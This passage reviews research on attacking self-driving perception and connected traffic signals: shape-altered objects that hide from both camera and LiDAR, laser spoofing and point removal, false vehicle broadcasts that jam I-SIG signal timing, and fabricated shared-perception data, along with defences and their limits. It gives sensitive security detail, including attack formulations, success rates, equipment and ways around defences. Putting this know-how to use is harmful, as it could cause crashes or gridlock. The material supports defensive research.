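The 2021 study extended the method to both sensors. Its joint first authors were Yulong Cao and Dawei Yang of Michigan, Ningfei Wang of Irvine, and Chaowei Xiao of NVIDIA and Arizona State University. They reasoned that an object's shape determines where laser pulses hit it and how it looks in a photograph, so one set of dents could affect both sensors. They left the object's colours unchanged because strange colours would make it conspicuous.

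In simplified form, the search for the altered shape S′ is:

min over S′ of the average over t of [C_L(t(S′)) + C_C(t(S′)) + λ·R(S′)]

subject to no corner moving more than ε along any axis

C_L and C_C are the LiDAR and camera networks' confidence that an object is present. The transformation t shifts and turns the object slightly so that the attack still works as the car approaches. R penalises surfaces too rough to print and shapes that extend below the road, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

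The search needs to know how moving each corner would change both confidence values. Existing graphics methods could calculate this for the camera image, but in Apollo's LiDAR grid, as in the 2019 laser attack, a point jumps from one cell to the next. The team first smoothed the jump by sharing each point among the eight nearest cells. For cells one unit wide, a point that lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 units from a cell's centre along the three axes gets a share of

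0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

in that cell, although it lies entirely inside. The researchers therefore used a steep S-shaped curve, which gives a share close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside but has no sudden jump. For the traffic cone, the full method succeeded in all 100 test scenes. Random dents of a similar size succeeded in 8, and a search without this gradient information in 9.

The team altered a one-metre-high traffic cone, a bench, and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. It inserted each into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 metres ahead of the vehicle, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. The detectors, from Apollo and Autoware, had found the unaltered object in every scene. An attack succeeded only if the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed the altered object. No rule for merging the two detectors' results could then recover the object, because neither had reported it.

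The attack succeeded in every scene with the cone and the bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with the toy car, depending on the pair of detectors. It moved no corner of an object more than 2 centimetres along any axis. When corners could move at most half a centimetre, the attack with the cone still succeeded in 76% of scenes. The search was white-box, but toy cars designed against one pair of detectors fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time on average.

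### Simulated crashes and a tabletop road

In the LGSVL simulator, Apollo 5.0 drove at 30 km/h along a single lane with a cone in the middle. It hit the cone in all 100 runs with the altered cone and stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary one. The runs differed only slightly in path and message timing, so they are effectively one scenario repeated. They show that the cone can stay hidden throughout an approach, since the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed it in every frame.

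The physical tests were more limited. Early in the project, the team drove a car with a LiDAR around an altered, printed 75-centimetre cube. Apollo's 2.5 LiDAR detector found the altered cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain one in 84 of 99. The researchers lost access to the car before they could test the camera.

They then ran a test on a model road made of printed paper, using a cone less than a sixth of full size, a real LiDAR and a phone camera. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected the ordinary cone at 19. At full scale, the positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. They did not test a full-size object with both sensors on a moving car.

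### Why an object is different from an injected signal

The printed, dented cone is an adversarial example like the stop-sign stickers, not a transduction attack, because it doesn't interfere with the sensors. A perfect LiDAR and a perfect camera would both record it accurately. As with mirrors, random pulse timing and pulse fingerprinting don't stop the attack because the echoes are genuine.

A printed object that fools both cameras and LiDAR also weakens the case for using sensors that work on different physical principles. Such sensors respond to different injected signals, but they all observe the same object. An attacker with separate devices for the camera and the LiDAR would have to synchronise them and aim both at a moving car. A printed object requires no synchronising or aiming, and it can affect every passing vehicle whose detectors share the weakness.

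Unlike a laser, an object placed on the road can hide only itself, so it cannot make a pedestrian disappear, and it remains there as evidence. The harm depends on the object the car hits, and Cao, Wang and their co-authors argued that an attacker could make it heavy enough to damage a car.

Defenses have to improve the detectors or add other views of the object. Smoothing the sensor data cut the success rate of the attack with the altered cone from 100% to 66% without affecting detection of ordinary cones. Retraining YOLO v3 on altered objects cut the rate for the altered bench to 69%. Cao and colleagues also suggested mounting cameras and LiDARs farther apart, or adding radar, but did not test either.

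### When the camera is accurate but cannot measure distance

The printed object deceives both detectors. Hallyburton and colleagues tested a case more favourable to fusion, in which the attacker controls up to 200 LiDAR points and cannot interfere with the camera. Two of the tested systems, Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet, first detect objects in the camera image and then examine the LiDAR points in those directions. Two others, AVOD and EPNet, combine camera and LiDAR data inside a neural network.

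Spoofing a fake car on an open road, with nothing matching it in the camera image, generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion systems. EPNet was the exception, probably because it was already prone to false alarms, with nearly 40% of its detections false even without an attack. Fusion therefore stops the basic form of LiDAR spoofing in several designs. But the two Frustum systems get this protection by depending on the camera, so if it misses a car, they don't examine that car's LiDAR points.

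Hallyburton and colleagues then exploited the camera's weakness at judging distance. A car in a photograph could be small and near or large and far, so its outline defines a pyramid-shaped region, or frustum, that widens with distance. In their frustum attack, the attacker places false LiDAR points inside that region, in front of or behind a real car. The camera image shows a car in that direction, so the fusion software accepts the false distance.

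In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points. Adding 20 random points 7 metres behind it made Frustum PointNet report a car at the false position and miss the real one. The added points did not need to form the shape of a car.

The study ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on these four systems and three LiDAR-only detectors. The attacks could create a false detection for nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away. This result counts a car as vulnerable if any tested combination of distance and number of points worked, so it overstates the chance that a single attempt would succeed. More than 92% of sampled successful attacks got past CARLO, a Michigan defence, because few laser pulses appeared to pass through the false car. About 90% got past sequential view fusion, another Michigan defence, because the false points were consistent with the LiDAR's front view.

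False points could also mislead software that tracks objects over time. In one simulation, five false readings over a second made the car ahead appear to pull away, which would make adaptive cruise control speed up towards it. The paper counts Apollo, which merges the results of separate detectors, as the eighth vulnerable system. The evidence is one driving scenario in which the researchers altered recorded data and Apollo braked hard for a fake object.

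In the laboratory, the team put a real laser behind a parked car and moved false points closer and further away. The LiDAR was stationary, so the experiment did not test the aiming needed to attack a moving vehicle.

### When the software gives the accurate sensor too little weight

An attacker may be able to fool a fusion model without interfering with the LiDAR. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes an attack through the camera alone, using a patch attached to a vehicle. The patch made a model miss the vehicle, even though the LiDAR data was accurate and LiDAR contributes more than cameras to 3D detection.

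*ATLAS* tested the opposite case, with false LiDAR data. One of its nine detectors, LoGoNet, combines cameras and LiDAR. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against LoGoNet and two LiDAR-only detectors.

| Detector | Input | Fake parked car, 500–1,000 points | Real car hidden, 20° sector | Real car hidden, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | one LiDAR sweep | 32% | 100% | 77% |
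| LoGoNet | one LiDAR sweep and camera | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PTT | 32 LiDAR sweeps | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Attacking the wider sector is less effective because the simulated laser removes only 90% of the points there, compared with all of them at 20 degrees. The camera gave LoGoNet a small advantage at 60 degrees and none at 20. However, an attack counts as hiding a car unless the detector's box closely matches the true one, so a system that used the camera to notice the car but misjudged its distance would still fail. Combining many sweeps helped PTT resist removal attacks but made it easier to fool with a fake car.

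Results for one system don't show how well fusion works in general, but they fit the condition in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* that several kinds of LiDAR attack affect driving only if LiDAR dominates the fusion. These attacks include hiding obstacles, slowing down detection, and corrupting the vehicle's estimate of its own position. If LiDAR dominates, adding a camera improves accuracy without providing an independent check.

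### False evidence for several sensors

An attacker could also feed both sensors matching false data. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, propose projecting an infrared pattern for the camera while injecting LiDAR points at the corresponding position. They simulated the result by pasting objects into images and point clouds from 400 KITTI scenes, and 342 of the false cars and pedestrians (85.5%) passed as real.

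The combined success rate is weaker evidence against fusion than it appears, because it doesn't show how much the false image contributed. The detector was PointPillars, which in its standard form uses only LiDAR, and earlier studies had fooled it without altering an image. The simulation also skips the hardest physical step, keeping two signals aligned on a moving car to within tens of milliseconds.

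Adding radar would give an attacker a third sensor to fool. The 2021 team warned that changing an object's shape might affect radar too. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, reports that a 2024 study by Li and others used a single object to attack camera, LiDAR and radar together. More sensors make it harder to find an attack that works, but they do not guarantee that at least one of them will lead to a correct detection.

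Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to interpret the scene and choose actions. These systems vary in which sensors they use and how they combine them. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested several against adversarial patches in the CARLA simulator, but limited the tests to camera-only systems so that it could compare them directly. Its results therefore cannot show whether adding LiDAR would protect such a system.

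## False vehicle messages that jam intelligent traffic signals

Some traffic lights set their timing using data that cars broadcast. In a US government programme on connected vehicles, each car carries a radio unit that repeatedly broadcasts its position and speed to a roadside unit at the junction. Chen and colleagues studied the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), a design sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that uses these messages to decide how long each light stays green. Tests at real junctions in Arizona and California found that I-SIG cut total vehicle delay by 26.6%, but the Michigan team calculated that false messages from a single car could more than cancel that benefit.

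### How I-SIG plans the green lights

A large junction typically has eight signals, four for left turns and four for through traffic. I-SIG divides them into two groups, roughly one for each road, which take turns, called stages. At the start of a stage, the software estimates when every approaching car will reach the stop line and enters the cars in a table by arrival time and signal. Cars already waiting go in the row for zero seconds.

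An algorithm called COP (Controlled Optimization of Phases) then searches for the green times that minimise

total delay = Σ (rᵢ − aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the moment car i arrives and rᵢ is the moment the queue in front of it has cleared and it can go. I-SIG fixes the green times only for the stage that is about to begin, and plans again with fresh messages at the next one.

In theory, COP can plan as many stages ahead as it needs to serve every car, but the roadside unit has to finish planning within the shortest permitted green, usually five to seven seconds. The developers told Chen's team that planning three stages took more than three seconds on their hardware, which was too risky, so they set the default to two. Without an attack, this was a sensible choice because total delay was only 6.5% higher than with five stages.

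With two stages, however, the plan gives each signal only one green, and some cars may not get through during it. I-SIG therefore first finds the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then chooses the one with the least delay.

### One late car

In a simplified example, a junction has one signal for each road. Ten cars are waiting on the side street, and the main street needs another 10 seconds of green for its last real car. Changing the lights takes 6 seconds, so the side street should get its green after 16 seconds.

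The attacker now sends a message falsely reporting that a car will arrive on the main street in 40 seconds. The plan has only one green for that street, so the light has to stay green for 40 seconds to serve the car, if the maximum green time allows it. The side street then has to wait 46 seconds, and each of its ten cars loses 30 seconds, or 300 seconds in total.

Planning one more stage would avoid this. If the ten cars need 20 seconds to clear, the main street turns green again after 16 + 20 + 6 = 42 seconds, and the late car waits only 2 seconds. A real late car would also stretch the green under two-stage planning, but an attacker can fake one every time.

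Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage". They measured it on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic at a typical junction. For each snapshot they tried every possible false arrival (131 arrival times at each of eight signals) and kept the most harmful. Under two-stage planning, total delay rose in 99.9% of snapshots, by an average of 68.1%. Under five-stage planning, the average rise was 11.5%.

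I-SIG cuts delay by 26.6%, and the attack increases it by 68.1%. The team combined the two figures (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234), which implies that delay under attack would be 23.4% higher than without I-SIG. This comparison is rough because the first figure comes from road tests and the second from a calculation on simulated traffic.

A laptop would need about eight minutes to try every option, but the attacker has only a few seconds before the next plan. Because the attacker's car receives the same broadcasts as the roadside unit and the I-SIG code is public, the laptop can predict the next plan and test only the most promising options. Under two-stage planning, about four tries per plan increased delay almost as much as trying every option.

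### Why a signed message can be false

The Department of Transportation designed a certificate system for these broadcasts. Every car signs its messages digitally, and the receiver verifies the signature before acting on them. A valid signature shows which certified unit sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the car's reported position is correct.

The team assumed that the certificate system works perfectly and that the attacker controls the radio unit in a car, possibly their own, or feeds that unit false readings through the car's internal network. The false message therefore carries a genuine signature, and the project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, states that the certificates cannot prevent the attack. I-SIG checks that the reported position lies within its map of the junction, but an attacker can easily choose one that does.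 The attacking car need not be in traffic, and in the team's simulation it was parked nearby.

I-SIG accepts a vehicle's false data without checking it, as driving software does with a fake LiDAR echo, although this attack involves no sensor physics. The attacker also doesn't have to aim at a small moving target, which is the hardest part of the laser attacks. However, the attacker has to tamper with a certified car and sign every false message with that car's identity, so an authority that detects the fraud could revoke the certificate.

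### Queues of cars that do not exist

COP works much less well if fewer than about 95% of cars broadcast. The Department of Transportation estimated that reaching that share would take 25 to 30 years after the radios became mandatory in new cars. Until then, I-SIG uses a second algorithm, EVLS (Estimation of Location and Speed), to estimate where the cars that don't broadcast are.

In each lane, EVLS finds the stationary broadcasting car furthest from the stop line. It assumes waiting cars fill the lane up to that point, with 6.56 metres for each. If a single message reports a car standing still 200 metres back in an empty lane, EVLS estimates a queue of 200/6.56, or about 30 cars. COP then gives that lane a long green while real cars wait elsewhere.

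In the snapshot tests, these false queues raised total delay by about a third, whether 25%, 50% or 75% of cars were broadcasting. The late-car attack did more damage under two-stage planning, and the false queue did more under five-stage planning.

### An hour of attacks on a simulated junction

The snapshot tests measured the effect of one false message at a time. To test a sustained attack, the team filmed a junction near the Michigan campus for an hour in May 2017, counted the vehicles by hand and reproduced the traffic in VISSIM, a commercial simulator. In each hour-long run, the attacker could send a false message every time I-SIG made a plan. Cost and ethical concerns kept the researchers from trying this on a real road.

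The table gives the average increase in total delay over three runs. Each column uses the attack that suited that setting.

| Share of cars broadcasting | Two-stage planning (default) | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Under two-stage planning, the share of broadcasting cars made little difference until it fell to 25%, where errors in the EVLS estimates weakened the attack. Under five-stage planning, however, the attack did little when every car broadcast, because I-SIG then does not need EVLS, but it nearly tripled the delay when only some did.

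The extra stages let COP postpone a car to a later green, and a false queue can make it postpone the same real cars repeatedly. In the simulation, the left-turn lanes overflowed and blocked the through lanes. The through lanes then appeared to hold more than 80 waiting cars, some of them false, so COP gave the left turn the shortest possible green even though the left-turn queue was causing the blockage. Faster roadside computers would therefore remove the late-car weakness but leave the junction open to a worse jam until almost every car broadcasts.

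In one run of the study's false-queue attack, nearly 600 cars arrived on the northbound approach after about the 19-minute mark. About half of them needed nearly three minutes for a trip that normally takes 28 seconds, and 22% needed more than seven minutes. These delays are for one approach in one run, with 75% of cars broadcasting and five-stage planning, which was not the default. But the attack blocked at least one approach in every run.

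All of these tests gave the attacker full knowledge of I-SIG's algorithms. In 2021, Huang, Feng and colleagues, including Chen, Mao and Liu, tested an attack that does not require it. The attacker trains a surrogate model to imitate the signal's decisions, then uses the model to choose false data. The team reported that this attack also significantly increased delay at an I-SIG junction. The result matters most for commercial systems whose code is secret.

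### Checking the messages against cameras

I-SIG's only information about a car came from the car itself, so analyzing the messages alone could not reliably detect an attacker who sent plausible false data. Chen and colleagues suggested comparing the messages with data from sensors that the road authority controls, such as the detectors already buried at many stop lines.

Shen, Wan, Chen, Feng, Mao and colleagues built a version that uses traffic cameras in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. The main difficulty is range. A camera can locate cars up to about 100 metres away, but the radio covers more than 300 metres, and the most harmful false positions are usually at the far end of the radio's range.

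The team filled the gap with a standard model of how drivers follow one another. A driver moving at speed v keeps a distance of about

s = v·τ + d

behind the car in front, where τ is a reaction time of 1 to 1.7 seconds and d is the gap between stationary cars, measured from one car's position to the next. At 10 metres per second, with τ = 1.5 seconds and d = 7 metres, the next car should be 22 metres behind. If its message says 30 metres, its suspicion score is 8. The detector starts with cars that the camera can see and works outwards, using each car to predict the next. For cars that do not broadcast, it waits until they come into view and then works out where they must have been.

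Honest drivers also deviate from the model, for example by changing lanes, so the detector does not rely on the score alone. It removes each of the five most suspicious cars in turn and reruns the signal planning. If removing a car cuts the total delay by more than a set threshold, the detector flags that car.

In simulation, the attacker's car was always among the top five. When every car broadcast, the detector caught every attack without a false alarm. With a quarter of cars broadcasting, it caught 95.4% of attacks if the operator accepted false alarms on 7% of plans, but only 69.6% if the limit was 1%. I-SIG made roughly 70 to 140 plans in each 67-minute simulation, so a 7% rate would mean about five to ten false alarms. Some of these come from ordinary driving, such as when a driver stops in an empty lane to wait for a gap in the next one and EVLS estimates a queue that isn't there.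 Shen and colleagues suggest combining the results from several plans to filter out such cases.

The method tolerated camera errors three times as large as normal, and the team estimated that it could run on cheap hardware within one signal stage. But the tests covered only the two original attacks. An attacker who knew about the detector might choose a less harmful position that fits the driving model.

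### False data in shared perception

Later work at Michigan studied cars that share much more than position and speed. In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles exchange LiDAR measurements so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues examined what one dishonest participant could do in such a system in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023). Mao and Chen were again co-authors.

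Vehicles can share raw point clouds, partly processed data from inside a neural network, or lists of detected objects. The attacker controls one of the vehicles and alters its data before sending it. As with traffic signals, message security doesn't help, because it protects the data only after the attacker has altered it.

To add a false car to a point cloud, the attacker places a 3D model of a car at the chosen spot, calculates where their own LiDAR's beams would hit it, and replaces the real points in those directions. The laser attacks could create only a limited number of points, but this attacker can rewrite the whole scan. The false points obey the physical rules that defences such as CARLO check. To hide a real car, the attacker uses the same method but replaces the car model with a shape designed to go undetected.

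Processed data is harder to falsify by hand, so the attacker uses the network's internals to calculate a change. They already have the network, because every participant needs a copy. The attacker also has little time, because a LiDAR completes a sweep about every 100 milliseconds. They therefore prepare each change from the previous sweep, then shift it to match the target's movement.

The team tested 300 simulated scenes for adding objects and 300 for removing them, with three to five vehicles in each. When vehicles shared raw point clouds, adding an object succeeded in 86.0% of cases and removing one in 87.3%. When they shared processed data, the rates were 90.0% and 99.3%. When they shared only lists of objects, adding a false entry succeeded in 98.7% of cases but leaving out a real one in only 0.3%, presumably because other vehicles still reported it.

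The researchers also recorded eight scenarios with three LiDAR-equipped cars at Mcity, the university's test track, and used the recordings to emulate shared perception with Apollo. They reported that the attacks ran in real time and could cause collisions or hard braking.

Their defence has every vehicle share a simple map of which areas are free, occupied or out of sight. If one vehicle reports a car where another has a clear view of empty road, the conflict raises an alarm. Each vehicle also compares the merged map with the objects it has detected. According to the abstract, this caught 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3%. In the detailed results on simulated scenes, however, true-positive rates were about 80% for added objects and only 38% to 42.5% for removed ones. This is a serious gap because removal is the more dangerous attack. The check needs at least one honest vehicle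 with a view of the area.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a subtler attack that shifts the positions and angles of objects instead of adding or deleting them. The attacker observes the scene, predicts how it will develop and plans a series of small changes that lead the victim into unsafe driving while evading anomaly detection. The study also proposes a defence that is better at detecting these local changes because it checks individual objects.

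### Connected signals in the United States in 2026

In 2018, the Michigan team's project page described I-SIG as under deployment in New York City and Tampa, and the researchers notified the officials in charge. I-SIG used a short-range radio standard called DSRC. The US Federal Communications Commission has since set rules for moving from DSRC to a cellular-based standard, C-V2X (FCC, 2024), and roadside units that use DSRC may operate only until 14 December 2026 (FCC, 2025). The change does not fix the weakness in I-SIG, because C-V2X can carry the same position and speed messages.

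USDOT's plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, set a goal of connecting 25% of the intersections with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. According to ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, the federal government awarded $60 million in 2024 to projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah.

Most of the uses announced so far are narrower than I-SIG's. Route Fifty's *Cars that talk* (2024) reported that emergency crews and school bus drivers in several places could already trigger green lights remotely. In April 2026, the supplier OmniTrust (2026) announced a system for 750 junctions around Phoenix, which will begin with safety messages and signal priority for authorised vehicles. Another supplier, Iteris (2026), is helping to install bus priority at more than 320 junctions in Los Angeles County, due to be finished by October 2027. In Washington DC, the transport department,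 DDOT, began using data from connected vehicles in June 2026 to monitor more than 1,600 signals, but its engineers still decide on timing changes.

None of these announcements describes a system that, like I-SIG, uses broadcasts from ordinary cars to set every green light. Restricting priority to approved vehicles shuts out an attacker who has only a private car. But approval, like a signature, verifies the sender but not the vehicle's reported location, so a compromised unit on a bus or ambulance could still send a false request.

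## How far sensor attacks extend the threat model

The table compares what an attacker needs for pixel perturbations, altered objects, injected signals and false messages. The distances listed for sound and lasers are the longest in the experiments, and the distance for false messages is the range of the radio.

| | Pixel perturbation | Altered object | Signal injection | False message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
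| Access | The image inside the car's computer | The road or a sign | The sensor, through air or glass | A certified radio unit |
| Knowledge | The model, or many queries to it | Usually a model similar to the victim's | The type of sensor, sometimes its timing or the detector | How the receiving software plans |
| Equipment | A computer | A printer or paint | A speaker or laser, plus tracking gear for a moving car | A tampered radio unit and a laptop |
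| Distance | Any, once inside | Within the sensor's view | About 8 m for sound, 110 m for lasers | Over 300 m |
| Aim | None | None | Constant, for a laser on a moving car | None |
| Duration | While access lasts | Until someone removes the object | While the signal lasts | While the unit sends and its certificate is valid |
| Software fix | Can close the way in; the model stays fragile | Partial, by retraining | Partial; some sensors need replacing | Possible if the receiver can check messages against other sensors |

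Signal injection lets an attacker target one car and then switch off the laser, but the attacker must stay nearby for as long as the effect needs to last.

### A limit set by physics

Researchers who alter pixels usually keep the changes small, while Cao and colleagues limited their 2019 attack only by what the laser could do. Mathematically, the two constraints differ only in the set X of valid inputs, which was small at first for the laser attack.

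But laser equipment has improved quickly. Attackers could create about 10 false points in 2017, 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, injected more than 6,000 into the same Velodyne VLP-16 that the earlier teams had attacked. The team, which included Qi Alfred Chen, came from Irvine and Keio University in Japan. The false points covered more than 80 degrees, while a real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. An attacker can therefore copy all the points a real car would return, and a detector that reports a car is interpreting its input correctly.

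An attack like this doesn't need an adversarial example. It also undermines CARLO and sequential view fusion, the two Michigan defences that rely on a fake car having too few points. Each point in the copy is off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifts by about 35 centimetres between sweeps.

Sound may also get around defences designed for pixel attacks. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues argue that training a detector on adversarial examples will not help when sound distorts the image before the camera records it. They didn't test this claim, and it seems too strong. The detector receives the same blurred image whatever caused the blur, so training on suitable blurs could help.

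### Software without machine learning

False readings also affect programs that contain no neural network, such as a drone's flight controller, the planning algorithm in I-SIG, and software that finds a vehicle's position by matching successive LiDAR scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for how vulnerable this matching is to spoofing, used it to guide an attack, and demonstrated the attack on a robot travelling a long distance. Attacks on scan matching often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, until Nagata and colleagues varied the false points over time.

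Attackers were deceiving programs with false input long before machine learning, so sensor attacks extend the threat model of adversarial examples more than that of security in general. Conventional software can also be easier to defend, because engineers can specify what a valid reading looks like. Nagata and colleagues report that their check against inertial sensor data detected the attacks accurately and reduced the position error.

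### Attacks without digital access

Lasers and loudspeakers work from outside the car, as the stop-sign stickers did in 2017, so this advantage isn't specific to sensor attacks. Working from outside also limits the scale of an attack, because each laser has to be near its target, while a flaw in a carmaker's software might expose a whole fleet at once.

The practical value of these attacks depends on whether they work on current sensors, at normal speeds and against products on sale.

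### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Sato and colleagues' 2023 study covered nine LiDARs, three first-generation and six newer. Five of the newer ones randomise when they fire. The sixth, the Hesai XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting. It appears to send two pulses per measurement and to accept an echo only if its pulses have the same gap. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another.

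The VLP-16 was the only LiDAR on which the team could place a chosen pattern of points. The VLP-32c, also a first-generation model, prevented this by firing two lasers at once, so false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. The earlier studies all used the VLP-16 or assumed its weaknesses, so their injection attacks may not work on newer sensors.

With random timing, an error of Δt in the attacker's prediction moves a false point by c·Δt/2 towards or away from the LiDAR. The team measured the variation in each sensor, applied it to a simulated fake car, and ran five detectors on the result. The detectors accepted the fake in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, and in 16% to 34% on average with it.

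Those five detectors were all trained on KITTI scans. Results for one detector, PointPillars, show that the protection depended heavily on the training data.

| Training data | Fake car accepted, regular timing | Fake car accepted, random timing (average) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The Lyft and nuScenes versions could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, so scattering the points hardly mattered. The same sensitivity made them better than the Waymo and Apollo versions at detecting real cars under a removal attack.

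The paper lists distance errors for the sensors that are about double what the formula gives. For example, the RoboSense Helios varies its timing by about 5 nanoseconds (one standard deviation), which moves a point by 0.75 metres according to the formula, but the paper lists 1.5 metres. If the smaller errors are correct, the simulations may overstate the protection from weak randomisation.

Unlike random timing, fingerprinting worked better against removal attacks than against injection. Pulses fired at random occasionally matched the XT32's pattern, which let through about 100 false points, or 2.1%. Those were enough to pass for a car, so fingerprinting reduced the success of injection by only 3%. Removing a hundred points from a real car leaves most of it visible, and fingerprinting cut the success of removal attacks by 63% on average, compared with 35% for random timing.

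The team then simulated Apollo 7.0 driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. With each of three LiDARs, including the Helios, all ten runs ended in a collision when the removal attack began 18 metres away. With the XT32 there were no collisions, even when the attack began at 20 metres.

A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If the LiDAR splits its power among N pulses, its range falls to about 1/√N of the single-pulse range, so four pulses would halve it. Random timing doesn't reduce the range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it as the most cost-effective defence.

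The study did not include the LiDARs that Waymo builds for its own robotaxis, which the team couldn't buy, or sensors that use 1,550-nanometre light.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Aiming was the main unsolved problem in the Michigan experiments, which were run at no more than about 5 km/h. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tracked the target with an infrared camera that could see the LiDAR's own laser light. A LiDAR cannot hide this light because it must emit light to work.

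The team tested the system on a private road, where a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof past a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. The laser was at the roadside, up to 110 metres from the car. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, and higher speeds did not make the attack noticeably less effective.

Of the two LiDARs, the Livox Horizon had random timing and the Hesai AT128 had fingerprinting. To get past the fingerprint, the team sent pulses much more often while the LiDAR was scanning the pedestrian, so that some would match by chance. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, with the attack at 60 km/h and without any attack. It counts every attack the paper considers successful as a missed detection.

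| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing, attacked | Random timing, no attack | Fingerprinting, attacked | Fingerprinting, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The result for the Horizon is strong because a car travelling at 60 km/h cannot stop in time if it first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at that speed as 20 metres, and half a second of reaction time adds about 8 metres.

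The AT128 result is harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. The attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres, but a car might still brake in response to the occasional detections between 30 and 40 metres, depending on how many detections its software needs before it acts.

The team also tested a vehicle driven by Autoware. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the laser hid the car, the vehicle drove into it at 5 km/h. In another test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall of false points. Autoware was grouping neighbouring points into objects without a neural network, so the tests also directly demonstrate that software without machine learning is vulnerable.

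The self-driving vehicle used the first-generation VLP-32c. No run tested a newer LiDAR on a car driving itself at 60 km/h. The road was straight and flat, and the LiDAR's height was known in advance because the team's equipment aimed only from side to side.

### What software can repair

Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* reports one proposed remedy, teaching software to look for signs of spoofed reflections. In their 2025 paper, Sato and colleagues likewise expect the removal attack to be easy to detect, because it leaves a region of unusually random points.

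*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* seems to contradict this, describing the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Both claims can be true if software can recognise a disordered region but cannot tell which of its points are real. An update could then warn a car that it cannot see in one direction, but could not recover the missing pedestrian from the data.

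The car would still need a way to respond. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, as drivers should when they are unsure, but say the general problem of recovery is unsolved.

### Traffic-sign recognition in cars on sale

Tests on commercial systems are rarer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The researchers printed altered speed-limit signs without knowing the model's internals, and reported that the signs consistently fooled a car's system in real driving.

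*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which its authors call the first large-scale measurement on commercial systems, reported more mixed results from a broader set of tests. Existing academic attacks could succeed 100% of the time against certain functions, but they did not carry over well to other systems, and overall success was much lower than expected. Both studies used altered signs, so they show how well laboratory results carry over to products but not whether laser or sound attacks would work.

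"Spatial memorization" is a likely reason for the lower success, according to the 2024 study. If a system remembers a sign after detecting it, an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed in every frame. If an attack hides a sign in each frame independently with 85% probability, the chance of hiding it for ten frames in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real chance would be different, but an attack with a high success rate per frame can still fail often on the road.

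Memory could help an attacker who wants to create a false sign, since one detection might be enough. If frames are independent, an attack with a 10% chance of working in each frame has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten frames.

### The sceptics' case

The driving tests largely answer the objection that nobody could aim at a moving LiDAR, at least on a straight, flat road. Evidence is mixed on the objection that cars are protected because they track objects over time. In the 2023 simulations, attacks on the XT32 fooled the detector in up to 32% of cases but caused no crashes, probably because the tracking software kept the car in view. With the Helios, however, Apollo briefly detected the stationary car in one run, then lost it and hit it.

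An attack that fools the detector can still fail to cause a crash, because each later step depends on further conditions, which *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* lists. Percentages from detector tests therefore do not estimate how often cars would crash.

The sceptics' best argument is cost. The 2025 system used about $2,300 of components, plus about $11,400 of laboratory instruments and a laptop, though its builders say much cheaper parts could replace the most expensive instrument. Someone who wants to stop a car can throw a rock or park across the lane without any of this equipment. Sato and colleagues reply that spoofing attacks the technology itself, so it might appeal to someone who wants to damage a robotaxi company's reputation. That motive is plausible, but they offer no evidence that anyone has acted on it.

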